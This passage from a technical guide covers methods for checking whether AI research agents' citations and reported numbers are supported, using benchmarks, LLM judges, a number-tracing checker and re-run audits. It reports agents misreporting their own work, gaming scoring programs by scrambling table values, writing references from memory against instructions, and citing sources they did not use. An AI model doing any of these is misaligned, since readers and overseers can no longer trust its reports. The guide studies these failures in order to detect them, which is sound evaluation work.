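precision(c) = 0 if recall(s) = 0
             = 0 if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1
             = 1 otherwise
```

A citation therefore earns no precision point if the sentence lacks full support, or if the citation can't support the sentence alone and the remaining citations are enough without it. The benchmark averages recall over sentences and precision over citations.

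The following paragraph and its sources, A to E, are invented:

| Sentence | Cited | What the sources contain | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nights above 20 °C shortened grain filling in six wheat varieties. | A | A reports this result | 1 | A: 1 |
| In that greenhouse study, the difference was four to seven days. | A, B | A gives the figure; B is about wheat roots | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
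| Variety K flowers earlier than variety L and is more widely grown. | C, D | C gives flowering dates; D gives the area planted | 1 | C: 1, D: 1 |
| Irrigation cancels the effect of warm nights. | E | E tested irrigation only on cool nights | 0 | E: 0 |

Three of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 75 per cent. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67 per cent. Sources C and D both count because the sentence needs both. If B had reported the same four to seven days as A, it would have counted too. ALCE allows this kind of repetition because human writers often cite extra sources for important claims.

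Neither score is enough by itself. If the agent kept the irrigation sentence but deleted its citation, precision would rise to four out of five, or 80 per cent, even though the sentence would still be unsupported. Recall would stay at 75 per cent.

Small changes to the scoring rules can also change scores greatly. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same GPT-3.5 outputs with ALCE and with a revised measure. Precision was 39.5 per cent under ALCE and 72.3 per cent under the revision, while recall rose only from 23.7 to 26.1 per cent. The two measures therefore counted nearly the same sentences as supported, so the rise in precision must have come mostly from citations that ALCE treats as redundant or that belong to sentences without full support.

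### Support rates in deep research reports

In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 100 research tasks from experts in 22 fields, which Rao and colleagues also used to compare ten systems. A language model extracted each statement and the page it cited, and removed duplicates. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether the page supported the statement. Du and colleagues call the share of supported pairs citation accuracy. Perplexity's agent reached 90.2 per cent, Grok's 83.6, Gemini's 81.4 and OpenAI's 78.0. Gemini's agent was less accurate than Perplexity's but gave readers more usable evidence, with about 111 supported citations per task compared with 31.

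In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models on 130 questions. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence citing it. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of pages were relevant, but the share of cases in which the page supported the facts ranged from 39 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

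Scores on other tests fall in a similar range. Rasheed and colleagues report citation accuracy between 40 and 80 per cent for the systems audited in DeepTRACE. DRACO, by Zhong and colleagues (2026), grades reports on 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, and the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality, according to Rao and colleagues.

| Test | What the score describes | Result |
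|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Pairs of a statement and a page that supports it | 78–90% for four deep research agents |
| *Cited but Not Verified* | Pairs of a sentence and a page that supports its facts | 39–77% for 11 commercial models |
| DeepTRACE | Citation accuracy | 40–80% |
| DRACO | Graded citation quality | 65% for the best system |

The models in *Cited but Not Verified* are newer than those in DeepResearch Bench, yet most scored much lower. Citations are unlikely to have become so much worse in a year. Some of the gap may come from the agent that Onweller and colleagues built for their test and required to search to a minimum depth. Much of the rest probably comes from how the citations were scored.

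The invented paragraph shows how much the scoring method can change the result. Suppose a judge checks each sentence against one source at a time, as both of these tests do. Source A passes twice, and B and E fail as before. C and D now fail too, because neither alone supports the whole sentence about the two varieties. Only two of the six pairs pass, so the paragraph scores 33 per cent, although its recall is 75 per cent. If the judge accepted partial support, C and D would pass and the score would be 67 per cent.

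The results also depend on how a program assigns citations to sentences. When a citation appears at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues apply it to all the uncited sentences before it. This suits writers who cite once per paragraph, but it also attaches the source to background sentences it was not meant to support. Checking only the citation next to a claim has the opposite problem, because it cannot distinguish a misplaced link from a made-up fact. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) checks each claim against the adjacent citation, then against the other citations in the answer, and then against search results that the answer did not cite.

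How a benchmark treats pages that don't load can raise or lower its citation scores. Rao and colleagues believe that DeepResearch Bench assumes cited pages can be retrieved. Gemini's citation accuracy on that benchmark was 81.4 per cent, but 18.5 per cent of its addresses did not open in Rao and colleagues' test. If DeepResearch Bench had counted dead pages as failures, practically every live page would have had to support its statement. If it had left them out, about 66 per cent of all citations (0.815 × 0.814) would have had a live, supporting page. This estimate is rough because the two tests count different things and took place at different times, but it shows how large the effect could be.

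Even when a page loads, the judge may see only part of it. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, or very roughly 800 words, before judging relevance. If their fact check used the same extract, it would have failed any sentence whose evidence appeared later on the page. They also count a fact as unsupported when the judge is uncertain. Both choices would lower the scores, so 39 to 77 per cent shouldn't be read as the share of citations that a patient reader would accept.

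One result from Onweller and colleagues is harder to dismiss, because the scoring stayed the same while they varied how many tool calls a model could make, from 2 to 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share of citations with supported facts fell from 80 to 58 per cent. For GPT-5.4 it fell from 79 to 46 per cent with ten calls, and to 17 per cent with 150. They suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources, which fits what Hirsch and colleagues found about agents that summarise several documents together. The figures at two calls may not be very reliable, though, because they may be based on few citations. The exact figure for GPT-5.4, 78.6 per cent, is what 11 supported citations out of 14 would give.

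### How LLM judges compare with people

Gao and colleagues found that ALCE's automatic judge, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to recognise entailment, agreed with human annotators on 85.1 per cent of judgements for recall and 77.6 per cent for precision. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and ranges from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. Precision is harder to judge automatically, partly because the model can only output yes or no. A person may give credit to a source that supports half of a sentence, while the model marks it as irrelevant if the other sources are sufficient.

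Later comparisons give similar or worse results. Onweller and colleagues note that a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored about 80 per cent on AttributionBench, a test of attribution judgements, averaged across supported and unsupported claims. Hirsch and colleagues' judge matched human classifications for 76 per cent of sentences. In the CiteEval study, annotators also considered redundancy, credibility and missing evidence, and an entailment model's scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with theirs. Rao and colleagues report that a purpose-built measure reached 0.73. An entailment model may therefore be a fair guide to whether a source supports a claim but a poor measure of the citation's overall quality.

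Good agreement between an automatic judge and human annotators in one study does not establish it in another. Du and colleagues compared their automatic grades with those of more than 70 annotators, but only for the quality of reports, not for citations. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but report no rate of agreement.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a support rate. Suppose a judge accepts 85 per cent of the claims that have support and wrongly accepts 15 per cent of those that don't. If 90 per cent of claims really have support, the measured rate is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15, or 78 per cent. In general, if the judge accepts a share *a* of supported claims and a share *b* of unsupported ones, and the measured rate is *q*, the true rate is:

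```
p = (q − b) / (a − b)
```

People can label a sample of the same claims to estimate *a* and *b*. Without those labels, a result of 78 per cent could mean that an agent gets a fifth of its citations wrong, or a tenth.

An LLM judge that learned in training that warm nights shorten grain filling may accept the claim even if the cited passage doesn't contain it. With a long document, the judge may miss the relevant line or work from a summary that leaves it out. The verifier in *DeepFact* asks follow-up questions about each document to recover details missing from the summary. Judges can also favour longer answers or text from their own model. In DeepResearch Bench, a Gemini model judged Gemini's citations and ranked them below Perplexity's, so any favouritism wasn't strong enough to put Gemini first.

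Using an automatic judge to improve a system makes the judge's scores for that system less trustworthy. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one set of questions, the selected answers had a recall of 79.3 per cent according to human annotators and 83.9 per cent according to the automatic judge. Without selection, the two scores had been within a point of each other. The human scores also improved with selection, but part of the automatic gain came from choosing answers that happened to suit the judge. If an agent uses a judge to revise its citations, a different judge or a person should do the final test.

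### Sentences that overstate their source

In STORM, a program that writes Wikipedia-like articles, most citation errors came from loose paraphrases or from connections that the sources did not make, according to Rao and colleagues. Such errors are easy to miss because the page contains nearly the same words as the claim. The first sentence of the wheat report, "Warm nights shorten the period in which wheat grains fill", is a mild case. Most readers would accept it on the strength of the greenhouse passage, yet it is broader than the passage in every respect:

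| | Passage | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Six varieties | Wheat |
| Setting | A greenhouse | Not stated |
| Condition | Nights above 20 °C | Warm nights |
| Strength | The result of one experiment | A general fact |

If a report on wheat in dry fields used this sentence to recommend a variety, the difference in population could matter a great deal. In medicine, the same mistake could turn a result in mice or adults into advice for children. Whether such a sentence passes depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. The fact check that Onweller and colleagues used accepts facts that are "supported or consistent", and a claim about all wheat is consistent with a study of six varieties. A stricter method is to have the judge fill in a table like this one before deciding, so that it has to compare populations as well as topics.

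### Reviews and retracted papers

A sentence can match its source exactly and still cite the wrong kind of source. Suppose an agent reports the result of the greenhouse study but cites a review article that summarises it. The citation passes because the review contains the statement, but the reader can't see the data there, and if the review misreported the study, the agent has copied the mistake. If the report cites both the review and the original study, one experiment may also look like two independent findings. A program can flag many of these cases by checking whether the cited sentence has its own citation. If it does, the agent should find the original paper and check the claim there. Citing a review is fine when the claim is about the state of the evidence as a whole.

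Retracted papers pass a support check as easily as any other, since a retraction doesn't change the sentence the agent quoted. Rasheed and colleagues note that Wiley's investigations of fraudulent papers in its Hindawi journals had led to more than 11,300 retractions by 2024. A program can use the DOI from the existence check to look for a retraction notice. It should record the date of the lookup and repeat it before anyone relies on the report, because a journal may retract a paper after the agent has finished. Ding and colleagues found no benchmark that follows the whole chain from the claim through the citation and the passage to the reliability of the source.

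### Evidence the report leaves out

Suppose the wheat agent retrieved ten studies of night temperature. Eight found shorter grain filling, and two found no effect in well-watered plants. If the report describes only the eight and cites each correctly, recall and precision are both 100 per cent. Checking sentences one at a time can't reveal the omission, because the cited studies support every sentence. According to Rasheed and colleagues, the DeepTRACE audit found that deep research agents often gave one-sided and overconfident answers to questions on which people disagree. One of their four proposed measures of whether readers can audit a report is contradiction transparency, which concerns whether the report shows conflicts in its evidence.

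Finding omissions requires evidence from outside the report. If the agent kept its retrieved passages, a checker can look for uncited ones that contradict the main conclusions. In this example, that would turn up the two studies of well-watered plants. If the agent never found them, the checker has to run a new search with a neutral question, and another for studies that found no effect. This is too slow for every sentence in a long report, but it is worth doing for the few claims the conclusion depends on.

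## Checking that a number belongs to the experiment it describes

If the wheat report gave the daytime figure, 2.6 per cent, as the loss from warm nights, the sentence would be wrong even though the number was real and the code behind it ran. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, call this misattribution, meaning that the number exists in the agent's files but belongs to a different experiment, metric or run. They looked for such numbers in papers by research agents and built a program to check where each number came from.

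### Why 114 of 135 papers failed an integrity check

The papers come from the benchmark in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists, most of them from US Department of Energy laboratories, were asked to suggest unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, which produced 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents attempted each problem, working from the original paper, its code and its data. Each of the 135 submissions consists of a new paper, the code and the logs.

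OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to all the files, graded every submission four times. The integrity criteria include whether the reported numbers can be traced to the logs and whether the described method matches the code. Only 21 submissions met every integrity criterion, and none of them met all the criteria for completeness and scientific results.

Lee and colleagues describe the other 114 papers as not honest, which is harsher than the evidence justifies. Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted 2,376 verdicts on integrity criteria, about 18 per paper, of which 469 (20 per cent) were failures. A single failure is enough to fail a paper. If a paper had to meet only 90 per cent of the criteria, 31 would pass instead of 21.

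Most failures were mismatches between what the paper reported and what the agent had done. Agents failed the criteria on whether the paper matched the code in 52 per cent of cases, and those on tracing numbers in 38 per cent. They failed the criteria against hard-coded results, which an agent types in instead of computing, in only 1 per cent. Typical errors were a paper reporting 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

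Lee and colleagues describe how one such gap arose. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished. Because the program took its list of runs from the launch script, it reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

The pass rate also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions, and it passed 12, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six of the same 30. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine agents and wrote 11 of the 21 passing papers. Favouritism may not explain this, because Claude Opus 5.5 also found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents.

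### Where the unsupported numbers came from

A failed criterion doesn't show whether the agent invented a number or copied a real one from the wrong place. To find out, two members of the team labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. For each number, they saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries from the agent's files, and they could open other files.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
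|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result in the files gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the program extracted it by mistake | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89 per cent) were in the files, but under the wrong source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had deliberately sampled many numbers that their program had accepted, so they weighted each label by how many numbers it represented. This lowered the share to 81 per cent.

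These are the main patterns, with invented equivalents from the wheat report:

| Pattern | In an agent's paper | In the wheat report |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 was the standard deviation from a different run | The margin of error appears as the slope |
| Wrong model | A score of 0.9992 belonged to the baseline, not the new method | The daytime loss appears as the night loss |
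| Wrong average | One seed's result appeared as the mean of three | One region's loss appears as the loss across all 212 trials |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 came from a different version of the experiment | The loss in irrigated fields appears as the loss in dry ones |
| Unrelated line | A multiplier of 1.57 matched only a running time of 1.57 seconds | A loss of 4.1 per cent matches only a running time of 4.1 seconds |

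*RIDAR* (2026), which describes a system for auditing research agents, also distinguishes misdescribing work the agent did from reporting results with no record of any run. These problems need different remedies. Using a program to insert numbers from a results file, as in the placeholder method, would prevent many copying mistakes but would do little to stop an agent from inventing results and saving them to that file.

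However, the 81 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also searched the files for values they had deliberately made wrong, and 88 per cent of these matched something there. Invented numbers would therefore also mostly be labelled "wrong source", because the same digits would appear in a timer or log line somewhere. The multiplier of 1.57 may well be such a coincidence.

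Many of the wrong sources are closely related to the claim, such as the baseline's score on the same metric, and this is better evidence of misattribution. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say only a few matches were to unrelated lines, but they do not give a count for each pattern. Misattribution was probably the most common error, though its true share could be below 81 per cent.

Some of the six numbers with no source came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving the results, so these numbers weren't necessarily invented either.

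### How the checker traces a number

The obvious automatic test, searching the agent's files for the value, accepted 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers in the two labelled samples. A misattributed number is in the files by definition, so the search will find it.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number with the labels in the files. It uses no language model and gives the same answer every time. It extracts numbers from the paper that have at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. It ignores whole numbers such as the 212 trials. For each number it extracts, it keeps the surrounding 160 characters of text, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table.

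The check collects every number that a program wrote to a results file or log in the agent's files, along with the number's label and file path. It excludes the agent's notes and code, because a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.

**Matching the value.** An entry matches if it rounds to the number in the paper. With *v* for the number in the paper, *d* for its decimal places and *u* for the value in the file, the condition is:

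```
|λu − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)
```

Here λ is 1, and for percentages the checker also tries 100, so that 8.04% matches 0.0804.

**Scoring the context.** Let *C* be the set of words around the number in the paper and *E* the set of words attached to the entry. The score rises with the number of words they share and falls as either set grows:

```
s = |C ∩ E| / ( √|C ∪ E| × √|C| )
```

Suppose a table in the wheat report gives the slope under the words "yield", "slope", "night" and "temperature". The entry `night` in `results.json` has two words, "results" and "night". The table and the entry share one word out of five, so the score is 1 / (√5 × √4), or 0.22. The entry `day` shares no words and scores 0. The checker keeps the highest score among the matching entries and skips bulk data such as long lists of readings.

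**Comparing with false values.** A high score can be a coincidence if the file contains many similar numbers with similar labels. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten false values close to the real one, which are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units above and below it in the last decimal place. It then calculates:

```
p = (1 + false values that score at least as high) / (1 + all false values)
```

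If none of the ten has a score as high as the real number's, *p* is 1/11, or 0.09. If one does, *p* is 2/11, or 0.18.

The checker certifies a number if its context score is at least 0.12 and *p* is at most 0.1. If it finds a matching value but either test fails, it labels the number unattributed. If it finds no match outside the bulk data, it labels the number untraced.

### Two numbers from the benchmark

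One agent's paper reported that an entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries in the agent's files matched. The better one had the label `half_chain_entropy_bits` and the value 0.87487, which rounds to 0.8749. Its context score was 0.38, because the sentence contained nearly the same words as the label. None of the ten false values, which ranged from 0.8739 to 0.8759, scored as high. The checker certified the number, and the annotator also labelled it traceable.

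Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder that worked from raw sensor data. This value matched 24 entries, so a plain search would have accepted it. The best match was a configuration setting the agent had chosen before the run. That match scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker left the number unattributed. The annotator labelled the number "wrong source".

The second example scored close to the threshold, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues had fixed the threshold before anyone labelled a number, so they could not have chosen it to fit the labels. The context score contributes most to separating traceable numbers from misattributed ones. Adding it to the value match raised precision, the share of accepted numbers that were traceable, from 77 to 92 per cent.

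The false values did not raise precision further, and they made the checker miss more traceable numbers. But in a separate test with numbers known to be wrong, they cut the share that the checker accepted from 18.9 to 1.3 per cent. They therefore mainly protect against invented numbers that happen to resemble a real entry.

### Results for the checker and a language model

The annotators labelled 211 numbers, excluding settings and extraction mistakes. The checker certified 85 of them, and 78 of those (92 per cent) were traceable. On papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had set aside for a final test, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. But the checker certified only about 23 per cent of all numbers after weighting, so a reader would still have to check most of a paper's numbers some other way.

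They also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' instructions, the surrounding text and the same three matching entries. The comparison below uses 129 numbers that were not used to tune any of the methods. Of these, 94 were traceable and 35 were not. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Method | Accepted | Traceable among these | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
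| Searching for the value | 127 | 94 | 33 of 35 |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 6 of 35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 11 of 35 |
| Checker and Claude both accept | 52 | 51 | 1 of 35 |

Claude found nearly all the traceable numbers, but across the full set of 211 it accepted 19 of the 47 numbers from the wrong source. The checker accepted seven of the 53 unsupported numbers in that set. In the table, 89 per cent of the numbers each method accepted were traceable, so a number Claude accepts isn't much less reliable than one the checker accepts. Claude let through more errors mainly because it accepted more numbers overall.

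How best to use the two checkers depends on how serious a mistake would be. If both accept a number, a reader can be fairly confident about where it came from. When only Claude accepted a number, it was traceable about 80 per cent of the time, which is enough to decide what to look at first but not enough for a number on which a conclusion depends.

Replacing word overlap with embeddings made the checker worse. At similar precision, it certified 21 of the 129 numbers instead of 57. A label such as `rel_l2_std` contains little ordinary language, and the checker has to distinguish `std` (standard deviation) from `mean`.

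### Why "not certified" does not mean "false"

In the final test, the checker left 31 numbers uncertified, but 19 of those were traceable, so a reader who treated all 31 as false would have been wrong about most of them. In the earlier sample, 61 of 95 uncertified numbers were traceable.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. For 13 of them, it had found the right entry, but the context score was slightly too low, usually because the sentence contained several results. The wheat slope's score, for example, would fall from 0.22 to 0.06 if it appeared in a sentence with 15 different words instead of a table cell with four. For another 18 numbers, a different entry scored higher, and for the remaining six, the false values matched just as well.

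The checker would also fail to certify the correct figure of 4.1 per cent in the wheat report. The results file contains only the slope, −0.0419, and the checker can multiply by 100 but can't apply the formula that converts the slope to a percentage. If the script had saved the slope without its minus sign, the checker would accept the incorrect figure of 4.2 and reject 4.1. An agent can avoid this by saving every number it intends to report, already converted, under a descriptive label such as `night_loss_percent`.

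Comparisons between agents need the same caution. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on 99 submissions containing 14,577 numbers. On average, it certified 76 per cent of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63 per cent in those of GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, and 8 to 17 per cent for each of the other seven agents. The set included only four papers by GPT-6 Astra.

They argue that the gap reflects how traceable the numbers are, because the checker found about half of the traceable numbers in the labelled sample for both GPT-5.6 Sol and the other agents. This argument is weak because they chose the sample so that about 40 per cent of each paper's numbers were certified, which pushes that rate towards the same value for every agent. Some of the gap could therefore come from clearer file labels or simpler sentences.

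The checker certified only 14 per cent of the numbers in Claude Opus 5.5's papers, yet the judge rated the papers' integrity about as highly as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge had only two or three criteria per paper on tracing numbers, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesise that it checked a few main results that were correct and missed problems elsewhere.

### Limits of the misattribution study

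The error rates come from one benchmark in computational and physical science, and the final test had only 60 numbers after settings were removed. The checker also needs papers in LaTeX, a typesetting format, and results in plain files, so it would need changes to handle other formats or databases.

The labels are somewhat uncertain. When the main annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, 15 labels stayed the same, and every change was towards "wrong source". In the final test, the two annotators agreed on 94 per cent of the 48 numbers that both had labelled. That figure includes four labels that the main annotator revised after an AI-assisted review found that they conflicted with the written rules. The other annotator had already chosen the revised label in all four cases, which is reassuring, but both annotators belonged to the research team.

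A certified number can also come from a bad analysis, such as one that matched the wheat trials to the wrong weather readings.

### The Chain-of-Evidence audit

The checker works only with files that already exist. Meng and colleagues, who proposed the Chain-of-Evidence standard, also built an audit that runs the code again. It consists of four checks:

- **Score verification** runs the submitted solution on the benchmark's official scoring program and compares the result with the main score in the paper. The score may differ by 1 per cent, or by three standard deviations if repeated runs vary more than that.
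- **Specification violation** asks language models whether the code breaks the rules of the task, for example by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program. A majority of five verdicts decides.
- **Reference verification** looks up each entry of the bibliography in several catalogues.
- **Method-code alignment** asks language models whether the paper describes the algorithm in the code. They may ignore missing details, but not a fundamentally different algorithm.

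Meng and colleagues applied the audit to 75 papers. Five systems each worked on five computing problems, such as sending data cheaply between cloud servers, and wrote three papers per problem. Score verification covers only 12 of each system's 15 papers because the score on one problem depends partly on hardware speed.

| System | Scores that matched | Papers that broke task rules | Hallucinated references | Papers that matched their code |
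|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |

DeepScientist did well on scores, but it did badly on references because it never used its search tools while writing. It had instructions to retrieve citations, but the logs of all 15 papers show that the model wrote every reference from memory. AutoResearchClaw's three hallucinated references are less serious than they look, because all three are the same entry, which gives a real paper the wrong title.

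The same Google team designed the standard, the audit and ScientistOne, which came first on every check. ScientistOne's writing pipeline verifies much of what the audit measures, so its lead partly shows that it does what its designers intended. Meng and Pfister call the system an experimental prototype. An independent team might have chosen other checks, such as whether cited papers support the sentences that cite them, which this audit does not test.

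The team also had to adapt the competing systems to the benchmark. For the AI Scientist, it added a step that selected the best-scoring solution, but the writing stage still used one that a language model had chosen. The paper and the submitted code therefore contained different algorithms in all 15 runs, and the team did not regenerate the papers after finding this. Meng and colleagues advise against comparing the AI Scientist with the other systems on task rules and method-code alignment, but they consider its score results valid. It seems safer to set the score results aside too, because a paper about one solution is unlikely to give the score of another.

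Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 solutions crashed because they needed helper files that were missing from the submission. Their scores can't be reproduced from the submitted files, but this doesn't show that they were false when the agent reported them.

The check for broken rules missed a case in ScientistOne's own work. One task was to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier processing. Solutions from three systems, including ScientistOne, moved values between columns, which raised the score but scrambled the table. The scoring program checked the number of rows and characters but not whether values stayed in their columns. AI-Researcher's paper got the three violation verdicts needed to be flagged, but DeepScientist's got two and ScientistOne's got one, so the audit cleared those two papers. Meng and colleagues disclose this and say they did not estimate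 how many other faults the audit missed.

### What re-running the code catches

One of the AI Scientist's papers reported a score of 25.39, but running the submitted code gave 22.79. Meng and colleagues found 25.39 in the agent's files, in the results of a side experiment that had changed one part of the method. A search of the files would have found the number, and the checker might have accepted it, because related experiments often have similar labels.

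A re-run can also reveal a setting that the paper leaves out. Another solution scored 26.26 when the agent ran it and 22.34 when the auditors did, because its tuning step ran only if a certain environment variable was not set. The 26.26 in the files was genuine, but nobody could reproduce it from the code without knowing about the variable.

In the wheat example, different faults would show up in different checks:

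| Fault | Checking the number against the files | Re-running the script | Comparing the method with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report gives the daytime loss as the night loss | Can catch it | Misses it, because the script still produces both slopes | Misses it |
| The results file comes from an older version of the script | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
| The report describes a curve, but the script fits a straight line | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |

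Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, measured how often code reproduces a report's numbers but does not match its description. They examined 96 code repositories from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve published AI methods. The code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 of them, but in eight of those it differed from the report in some other way. In one of those eight, the report credited a lower error to a particular way of adding features to the data, but the code used a different method, which comparing the numbers alone would not have revealed.

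Experiments often can't be re-run. Shen and colleagues had to exclude 92 of the 188 repositories they started with, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. Among the rest, a lower score in the re-run did not always mean that the report was wrong. One repository reported an image quality score of 32.24, and the re-run gave 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so the full method could not run. Shen and colleagues recorded this as "blocked" rather than "mismatched", and every re-run should make the same distinction.

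Neither method shows how many attempts the agent made. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation, in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Such a result does come from the run named in the report, and a re-run with the same seed may well reproduce it, but the apparent improvement could be luck. Ding and colleagues found that 67 per cent of the 24 systems they surveyed disclosed the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them. For the others, a reader would need the logs of the discarded runs.

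## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

Unlike a number in a report, which a program had to compute, a sentence about the literature may come from what the model learned in training rather than from the source it cites. To find out whether the citation is faithful, someone has to change what the model receives and see whether the sentence changes.

### Answering from memory and citing afterwards

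Suppose training has made "shorten grain filling" a very likely continuation of "Warm nights". The model writes the sentence, reaches the point where its instructions require a citation, and picks the passage that best matches what it has just written. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from retrieved passages.)

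Under one definition, a citation is faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. A reader can check the first two conditions but not the third. If a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a page that says so, the output looks the same whether the answer came from the page or from training.

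A reader can still check a claim that has an unfaithful citation, but the citation misleads anyone who takes good citations as a sign that the agent works from its sources. An agent that recites familiar facts and then finds matching papers could do very well on questions about common wheat varieties. It would have nothing to recite about a variety bred last year, and it might recite an old result that a newer trial had overturned. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, cautions against treating a model's legal citations as sufficient evidence of faithful reasoning.

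### Removing the passage

The simplest test is to delete the cited passage from the prompt and have the model write the answer again. If the sentence that cited it disappears, the model probably needed the passage. If the sentence comes back unchanged, the model could have written it from memory or from another passage.

One rerun proves little, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. A tester could run the prompt ten times with the passage and ten times without it. If the sentence appears nine times in the first set and eight in the second, the passage made little difference. The tester also has to decide whether a reworded sentence counts as the same one.

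A tester with access to the model's probabilities can avoid both problems by keeping the original sentence and calculating how likely the model would have been to write it without the passage. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) describes a related method that compares the model's probabilities with and without each sentence of the context and ranks the sentences by how much the probabilities change.

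Removing the passage shows whether the model needed it, but the model could have used the passage without needing it. It may have taken the fact from the greenhouse study and then, once the study was removed, produced the same fact from memory. An unchanged sentence is therefore a reason to suspect that the citation was unfaithful, but doesn't prove it.

### Changing a fact in the passage

A tester can check whether an answer came from the passage or from the model's memory by editing the passage to contradict what the model remembers. If the edited passage says that warm nights lengthen grain filling and the model writes "lengthen", it followed the passage. If the model still writes "shorten" and cites the edited passage, the citation is wrong. Wallat and colleagues also count a model as faithful if it relies on other evidence or its memory, as long as it stops citing the edited passage.

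Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four open models false documents, such as one naming Tokyo as the capital of France. They told the models to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted what they knew. Each model gave the false answer and named the document as its source in at least 92 per cent of these runs. The instruction probably contributed a lot to this result. The result also doesn't show that the models would have relied on the document if it had said "Paris", because they could then have given the same answer from memory.

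Changing a small detail in the source is a better test than reversing its conclusion. If someone changes "four to seven days" to "nine to twelve days" and the new figure appears in the answer, the model almost certainly got it from the edited passage. But this shows only where the number came from, and the model may already have known the general effect.

### ContextCite

An agent's prompt may contain dozens of passages, and several may contribute to one sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe a method that removes many random combinations of passages and estimates the effect of each passage from the results:

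1. Choose a random combination, with each passage having an even chance of staying in the prompt.
2. Calculate the probability that the model would write the original sentence from the remaining passages.
3. Convert this probability to log odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
4. Repeat this for the chosen number of combinations, then fit a linear model that predicts the log odds from the passages present.

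In the formula, *v* is a list of ones and zeros that marks which of the *d* passages stayed, and *f(v)* is the probability from step 2:

```
g(v) = log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) )

g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d
```

Each weight *w* is the score of one passage, and *b* estimates the log odds with no passages. ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. This works because a generated sentence usually depends on only a few passages. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98 removals.

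Suppose the wheat agent had three passages, which were the greenhouse study (A), a review of heat damage in crops (B) and a paper on wheat roots (C). In this invented example, C makes no difference, so the table leaves it out:

| Passages present | Probability of the grain-filling sentence | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 95% | 2.94 |
| A | 90% | 2.20 |
| B | 40% | −0.41 |
| Neither | 20% | −1.39 |

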